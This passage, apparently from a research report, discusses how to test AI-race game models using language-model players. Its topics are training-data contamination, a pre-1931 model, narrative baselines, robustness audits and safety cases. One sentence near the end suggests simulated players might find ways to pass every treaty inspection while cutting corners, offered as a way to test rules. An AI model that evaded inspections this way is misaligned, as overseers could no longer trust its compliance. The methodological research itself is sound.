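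Private results can also stop being useful as a test before they are published. If a researcher tries 20 prompts and keeps the one whose players come closest to the human data, the researcher has used those data to design the players, and agreement with them is no longer an independent test. The researcher would have to set some of the human games aside and use them only after the prompt is final.

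League and Dawson want access to classified information for their wargames, and models stored on the researchers' own machines. Their reasons include security and avoiding updates in the middle of a study. Local storage would also keep a private scenario away from the companies that train the models. But researchers can't use the most advanced commercial models this way, and those may be the ones that decision-makers consult.

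If the detailed records of Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise remain unpublished, researchers could ask a model to predict individual moves in them. The general findings would not be useful for this test because they have been public for some time. No published study appears to have compared simulated players with private results from an AI race game.

### A model from 1930

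The most radical method is to train a model only on text from before the narratives existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Apart from any later text that leaked in, the training data contains nothing about the prisoner's dilemma, nuclear deterrence or the idea of AGI.

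Levine and colleagues point out that nearly all other language models learned from the web, directly or through text that other models produced. They also trained a modern twin on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin is available for controlled comparisons on the project's page, talkie-lm, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The pair could play a disguised arms race. For example, two firms could be developing a new kind of engine for their navies, and each could finish its tests or skip some. An accident would turn both governments against the engine, which would serve as the shared cost in RAND's race model. The moves would have neutral names, and the rival would already have chosen to finish its tests. With the same payoffs as before, a player should skip tests only at the lower shared cost.

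| What the players do | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both skip tests at the low cost and finish them at the high cost | The players respond to the payoffs, and talkie does so without having read modern game theory |
| Only the modern twin skips tests at the high cost | Something in the modern text outweighs the payoffs |
| Both skip tests at the high cost | The AI and Cold War narratives are not needed to produce racing, though older writing or confusion might be |

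The second result would not prove that stories about arms races were responsible, because the twin's training text differs from talkie's in many other ways. Researchers could test the effect of the narratives more precisely by removing only them from modern text, as Tice and colleagues did with discussion of AI. The first and third results would be easier to interpret, since a model can't repeat modern narratives that weren't in its training text.

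No published study appears to have played an arms-race game with talkie and its twin, and there are good reasons to expect difficulties.

The first problem is talkie's limited ability. Luo and colleagues tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Talkie scored 49.8%, compared with 65.9% for a modern Qwen model less than a third of its size. It scored 35.6% on a set of hard grade-school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The larger Qwen model that Pham and colleagues tested often lost track of the race game, so talkie would probably need a much simpler game with a single choice.

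Levine and colleagues found that talkie was also weaker than its twin on standard tests, although the gap in knowledge shrank by about half when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Part of talkie's weakness comes from poor scans of old pages. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on machine-read text achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning of the machine-read text raised this to about 70%.

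A difference between talkie and its twin could also come from the wording of the game's instructions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag in the style of the 1800s, the Qwen model's score fell from 66% to 54%, while talkie's hardly changed. Researchers would therefore need to run the engine game in both old and modern English.

Both models would also have to play in their basic form, because the project offers an instruction-following version of talkie but not of the twin. A basic model only continues text, so researchers would have to give it several completed rounds and see which next move it assigns the highest probability. Those examples could themselves influence how it plays.

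Using the instruction-following version of talkie would bring back some modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained it on old books such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers, and used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to improve it further. They acknowledge that this makes its behavior less true to its period. An earlier version spoke in lists after such training. If this version made a cautious move in a game, the caution might therefore come from Claude.

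Despite its cutoff, talkie also learned some modern facts from its main training text, including Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues asked the instruction-following version about 1,025 events after 1930. It correctly described 0.9% of them, and never gave the right year as well. But it gave both for only 34.5% of events from before its cutoff, so it may have absorbed modern material that it can't recall on request. Questions about events also can't detect modern attitudes.

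Even a model with no leaks would have been trained on text about arms races. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World War, and writers in the 1920s argued over whether that race had caused the war. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers destroy humanity, had been staged in London and New York by 1923. Luo and colleagues' model has a cutoff of 1913, which excludes the war and the play but not the battleship race. It is also weaker than talkie and recalls only 6.2% of the events it should.

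Larger historical models would be more capable. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3. They estimated that enough old text exists to reach the level of GPT-3.5, which could play Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan crisis game. However, adding more text will not remove the older stories about arms races, and it makes accidentally including modern material more likely.

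Comparing models with different training cutoffs could help isolate the effect of writing about AI. Luo and colleagues mention families of small models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. Most of the writing on AI races appeared in the second half of that period. If models with later cutoffs accelerated more often under the same payoffs, that would suggest the newer writing had an effect. The web changed in many other ways over those years, so researchers would also need a comparison game unrelated to races.

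### What distance costs

Payne considered the problem of familiarity and chose a recognizable Cold War setting for the nuclear crisis games, arguing that a familiar frame lets models draw on relevant knowledge. Payne says completely new states would test whether models can reason about situations absent from their training, which is "arguably less policy-relevant."

The engine game leaves out much of what could make an AI race unusual. A rival can't copy a factory the way it can copy stolen software. Nobody knows how close AGI is or how dangerous it would be, and a company can use its own AI to speed up its research. A researcher who puts these features back also restores the details that a model can use to recognize the story.

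How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to test. RAND's race model also leaves out most of these features and reduces the race to a few numbers. A game about engines with the same numbers is a fair test of whether players respond to those numbers as the race model predicts. It can't show whether the leaders of AI companies see their situation in terms of those numbers. They will know that they are in an AI race, and many will have read the same stories that the language models were trained on.

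Researchers could therefore keep the payoffs the same and vary how closely the game's description resembles the published writing. One version might involve named AI companies, another invented AI companies, a third two drug companies, and a fourth two players with neutrally named moves. If play changed only when the description mentioned AI, the researchers would still have to find out why. The model might be repeating a story about AI, or it might be sensibly inferring that AI involves dangers that the payoff table leaves out.

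## How should a check with simulated players be designed and reported?

Researchers already have most of the methods they need to test a race model fairly, but no published study appears to have used them all together. The table combines them into an eight-step procedure, in which two steps are new proposals.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the race model's prediction | Established. Fernández Domingos and Han registered hypotheses before collecting data |
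| 2. Fix a narrative baseline | New proposal |
| 3. Choose conditions in which the two predictions differ | Common in science, but a new proposal for published narratives |
| 4. Test recognition and comprehension | Established separately. Barrie and Törnberg tested recognition, and Pham and colleagues tested comprehension |
| 5. Run plain and disguised versions | Established. Hua and colleagues did this with the First World War |
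| 6. Use models from several developers | Established |
| 7. Compare with a human benchmark | Established, but only about a third of the studies in the PIMMUR audit compared their results with human data |
| 8. Report every prompt and failed run | Established in part. Many papers publish only some of their prompts |

Researchers have to finish the first three steps before any model plays. Otherwise they could adjust either prediction to suit the result.

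### Two predictions, fixed before play

A race model's prediction has to include its settings. The evolutionary model's forecasts of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% Unsafe play hold only if players nearly always switch to strategies that earn more. As switching becomes more random, the four strategies become closer to equally common, and an equal mix plays Unsafe exactly half the time. A researcher who left this setting open could therefore count any rate of Unsafe play from 2% to 50% at the highest risk as a success.

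A narrative baseline is a forecast of what would happen if players followed the published narratives. To make one, researchers could list prominent texts about AI races that were public before the models' training cutoffs. Several readers who don't know the race model's prediction would find choices in the texts like those in the game. For each choice, they would record whether the company sped up or held back, and how dangerous speeding up was, according to the text. The readers' disagreements would give the forecast a range.

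Stories rarely express danger as a percentage, so the baseline will probably be about the same at every level of risk. The stories also conflict, as the two endings of *AI 2027* do. Averaging them would produce a forecast that matches none of them, so it would be better to write down one baseline for racing and another for restraint.

Researchers could also get a baseline from each model itself by giving it the setting, the roles and the names of the moves, but not the payoffs or the risk, and recording what it chooses. These choices would measure what the model associates with the situation, including any caution from post-training. If they differed greatly from the readers' forecast, which would measure what the texts contain, that would suggest the model had not simply absorbed the story the readers found.

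### A worked test on the two-player race

Suppose the readers forecast 90% Unsafe play at every level of risk, an invented figure representing the view that "everyone races". This forecast differs from the race model's prediction by only 9 percentage points at a 10% risk and 8 points at a 60% risk, but by 88 points at a 90% risk.

When Pham and colleagues ran two sets of 30 races with a small Qwen model, the margins of error were about four to ten points. With margins like these, a result of 95% at the lowest risk would fit both predictions, but 30 races would easily separate them at the highest risk.

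However, the 90% condition isn't enough on its own, because a player that is cautious whatever the risk would also play Safe there. The 10% condition can separate the race model from general caution, though not from the "everyone races" baseline. The researchers therefore have to read the three conditions together.

| Unsafe play at 10%, 60% and 90% risk | What it fits | Closest published play |
|---|---|---|
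| High, high, low | The race model | None |
| High, high, high | The "everyone races" baseline | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Low, low, low | Caution, from post-training or from stories about restraint | GPT-5-nano |
| High, low, low | A simple payoff rule, or a limit on acceptable risk | Probably Claude Opus 5 |
| Near the middle throughout | Neither prediction | People and GPT-5.4-nano |

The last column only illustrates how to read the table. Pham and colleagues did not set a narrative baseline before play, and their names for the moves, Safe and Unsafe, may have encouraged caution.

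The first pattern would count against the "everyone races" baseline, but it would not prove that the race model describes companies, because a capable player might have worked out the theoretical answer. People have also taken this test, and at a 90% risk they chose Unsafe 56% of the time. A language model that matched the race model's 2% would be playing very differently from people, so its agreement with the race model would not show that the race model describes how people play this game.

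The second pattern would fit an echo, but a player could also race at a 90% risk for good reasons. For example, always playing Unsafe earns slightly more than always playing Safe if the rival always plays Unsafe. To tell these apart, researchers could ask players to forecast the rival's moves, or pair them with a programmed rival whose strategy they know. A player that expects a careful rival and still always races at a 90% risk is either following a story or ignoring the setback.

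If play fits neither prediction, the researchers should report that both failed. They could then check whether the players understood the game and whether the average comes from two groups, one that nearly always plays Safe and one that nearly always plays Unsafe. A noisier version of the race model might fit the data, but they would have to test it on new games.

Testing more levels of risk would help distinguish between ways of deciding, because different ways imply different switching points. The table is derived from the payoffs and the analysis by Fernández Domingos and Han. Its second and fourth rows assume that the player chooses only between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe.

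| How the player decides | Maximum risk at which it switches to Safe |
|---|---|
| Picks the move that earns more if both companies always make it | About 13% |
| Expects a rival that always plays Safe | About 51% |
| Follows the evolutionary model | Just above 60% |
| Expects a rival that always plays Unsafe | About 92% |
| Follows the "everyone races" story | Never |

Adding conditions at 30% and 75% would separate most of these. A player that raced at 60% but not at 75% would match a detail of the race model that is in no familiar story about AI.

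### Checks on the players and the prompts

Before the races, researchers would give the instructions to separate copies of each language model, since answering questions about the experiment could influence the players' choices. They would ask each copy to name the experiment and forecast how often players choose Unsafe at each level of risk. A copy that forecasts 99%, 98% and 2% either knows the race model or can derive it, so it would be weak evidence if the same language model's players matched those figures. If a language model forecasts racing at every level of risk but plays Safe when the risk is 90%, it isn't following its own forecast.

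Other copies would take a comprehension test with a pass mark set in advance. Each question should come in at least two wordings. When Pham and colleagues rephrased 41 questions for their Qwen model, three answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Reversing the order of the answer choices made no difference on the seven questions where they tried it.

Researchers could separate the effect of the story from that of the labels by pairing each of two stories with each of three sets of labels. One story would be about AI and the other about another technology. The three sets of labels would be Safe and Unsafe, two neutral letters, and the same two letters swapped.

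With three levels of risk, models from five developers and 30 races for each combination, the design requires 2,700 races and about 48,600 moves. If each race cost $3.40, as a game of *TextCraft* did, the total would be roughly $9,000. The race game is simpler than *TextCraft*, but the latest models may cost more to run.

The instructions in the human experiment didn't mention AI, so researchers should first compare its participants with simulated players who read the same text. To test models trained after the results became public, researchers would also need to run new games with people.

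### What to report

Pham and colleagues distinguish exploratory pilots from confirmatory studies, which test a question under a plan fixed in advance. They count a result as confirmatory only if there is a record of the exact model, the number of completed races, the rules for excluding data, and digital fingerprints of the prompts and settings that would reveal later changes. They describe all their own findings as exploratory by this standard.

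The researchers also save every prompt, reply and retry. If a player's reply doesn't contain a usable move, the software substitutes one. Because the substitution changes the rest of the race, they mark the whole race as contaminated.

Failed runs can bias a result when the failures depend on which move the player would have made. Suppose a model refuses to cut corners and stops playing in 30 of 100 races, then plays Unsafe 80% of the time in the other 70. The rate of Unsafe play is 80% if only completed races are counted, but 56% if the refusals are counted as Safe play.

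The human experiment is a good example of full reporting. Fernández Domingos and Han account for all 131 recruits who did not finish: 87 ran out of time before the race, 27 failed the comprehension test, four left early, three never got a partner, and ten were in pairs that broke up during the race. They also list their changes to the original plan.

Researchers should also state the closest claim their results don't support. Pham and colleagues do this for many of the studies they cite, listing an "excluded overclaim" next to what each study supports. Researchers running a race study could report, for example, that their players slowed down when the risk of a private setback was 90%, but that this doesn't show companies would slow down to protect the public.

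### Robustness audits and safety cases

Several groups want stricter standards for such simulations. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a claim should be only as strong as the tests showing that it survives reasonable changes to the simulation. Their evidence comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simulated social network, not an AI race.

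In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, players received the same persona, a strategic player that maximizes its payoff, as either a paragraph or a bulleted list. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list. The gap was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about one point for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds had little effect on GPT-5.2, so not every detail needs the same attention.

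Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks when a simulation only generates ideas, stronger ones when it is meant to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it supports a policy. In their five-step audit, researchers state the claim, list the design choices that could affect it, decide in advance which changes to make and what results would mean the claim holds, report the results, and limit the claim to what the results support. The possible verdicts are robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive and inconclusive.

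In the race game, the claim might be that players become more careful when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. If the claim held for two companies but not for five, it would be scope-limited, because the number of companies is a real feature of a race. If it failed when the rules were written as a table, it would be implementation-sensitive.

An audit like this can expose results that depend on incidental wording, but a model that is repeating what has been written about AI races could easily pass it. If the model has learned that rivals always race, it may race whether its instructions are a paragraph or a table. Robustness audits therefore can't replace the narrative baseline or the human benchmark. Ye and colleagues accept that even claims that pass an audit may be weaker evidence than studies of people.

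Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, add that simulations that claim to explain behavior should explain more than simple rules do. In the race game, researchers could compare each language model with a one-line program that copies the rival's last move. If the program predicted people's choices just as well, the language model would have added little. Taillandier and colleagues also warn that an exact simulated environment can make the behavior inside it seem more credible than it is. For example, a race game can calculate every payoff correctly and still have players that behave nothing like executives.

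Matlin and Mark Riedl take the stricter position that no wargame of this kind should inform policy without an auditable safety case. Engineers use safety cases to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a race game, that use might be advising a government on whether to limit the number of AI companies. The safety case would have to show that the rules represent the relevant incentives, that the players understood them, that the advice doesn't depend on wording, and that the players respond to extra competitors as people do. Outsiders would need access to the evidence for each claim.

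The races that Pham and colleagues ran with three to five companies could not support such a safety case, because they have no human benchmark. A safety case would make that gap hard to overlook, whereas a policymaker reading a summary of the results might miss it. The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it choose the argument. They could describe prompts and software in detail and still assume that the players are not influenced by what they have read, so auditors would have to ask specifically for evidence for that assumption.

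*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) also recommends that developers publish reports on how they built and deployed a simulation. It adds that researchers should not simulate populations without their participation. For an AI race, participation could mean asking company staff and officials whether the available moves resemble their real options.

### The case for exploratory use

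Supporters of exploratory use reply that the simulations were never meant to predict outcomes. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes serious wargaming as a way for experts to explore the strategic implications of decisions and learn from experience. Leo Keay, whose nuclear simulations feature in the RUSI essay, uses language models to map how a crisis could unfold. Keay argues that nuclear theory is already based on a few historical crises, some theoretical models and a limited number of games, so refusing to use simulations would mean relying on even less. This argument is stronger for AI races, which have no completed historical case.

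An exploration of possible outcomes is easily mistaken for a prediction. Keay reports that stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining are the most common outcomes, and that first use of nuclear weapons tends to come when a country faces defeat in a regional war. The simulation shows that these outcomes are possible, but how often they occur in it is evidence about real crises only if the players resemble real leaders. Rivera and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 about extrapolating from games between language models.

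Keay says that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led to conclusions about first use similar to the simulation's. But Keay's approach draws on both, and the model receives a collection of doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. If those lessons include the conclusions of the same exercises, the agreement is at least partly circular. Running the simulation without those lessons would show how much they contribute.

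Exploratory work needs some standards too. Taillandier and colleagues consider it defensible only if the main pattern survives repeated runs, rewording and a change of model, and if evidence could prove it wrong. That standard is sensible for a hypothesis about what usually happens, but it is too strict for a search for new options, because an idea that appears in only one run of one model may still be good.

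Policymakers may also come to trust a simulation too much. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study in emergency preparedness, found that simulations can become useful under specific design conditions, but warns that users may overlook a model's errors as their trust grows. A team that first used a race game to generate ideas could start treating its results as forecasts without deciding to. Labeling each result as an idea, an explanation or a forecast would make that change easier to notice.

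### Uses that do not need independent players

Simulated players can be useful even if they only repeat what they have read, such as for finding moves missing from a game. Before a game with people, they could describe freely what a company that is falling behind might do, such as offering to share a safety test in return for a common release date. Experts would then decide which proposals to add to the game, judging each on its merits wherever it came from. A move that the models never propose could still be realistic, because the published narratives may leave it out too.

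Simulated players can also test the rules. Fernández Domingos and Han told participants that the race would last ten rounds on average. The correct figure was nine, and they noticed the mistake only while analyzing the data. It was harmless, but a model asked to calculate the length from the rules might have caught it before anyone played. Simulated players can also look for loopholes, such as the single Unsafe move that beats a rival who always plays Safe. In a game about an AI treaty, a player might find a way to pass every inspection while cutting corners. People can then check the method it describes against the treaty's text.

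Researchers studying the published narratives themselves want the models to repeat them. They could give models the start of a race without any payoffs and record which moves come up often, which never do, and what the models expect from a Chinese company compared with an American one. They would still need readers to check the texts, because post-training may have hidden some of what the models learned.

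Language models could also play the rivals in training exercises for people. Taillandier and colleagues see the most practical value in interactive settings like these, where a believable opponent matters more than an accurate one. The main danger is that officials who always face rivals that race will learn to expect racing. Trainers could avoid this by instructing some rivals to keep their agreements.
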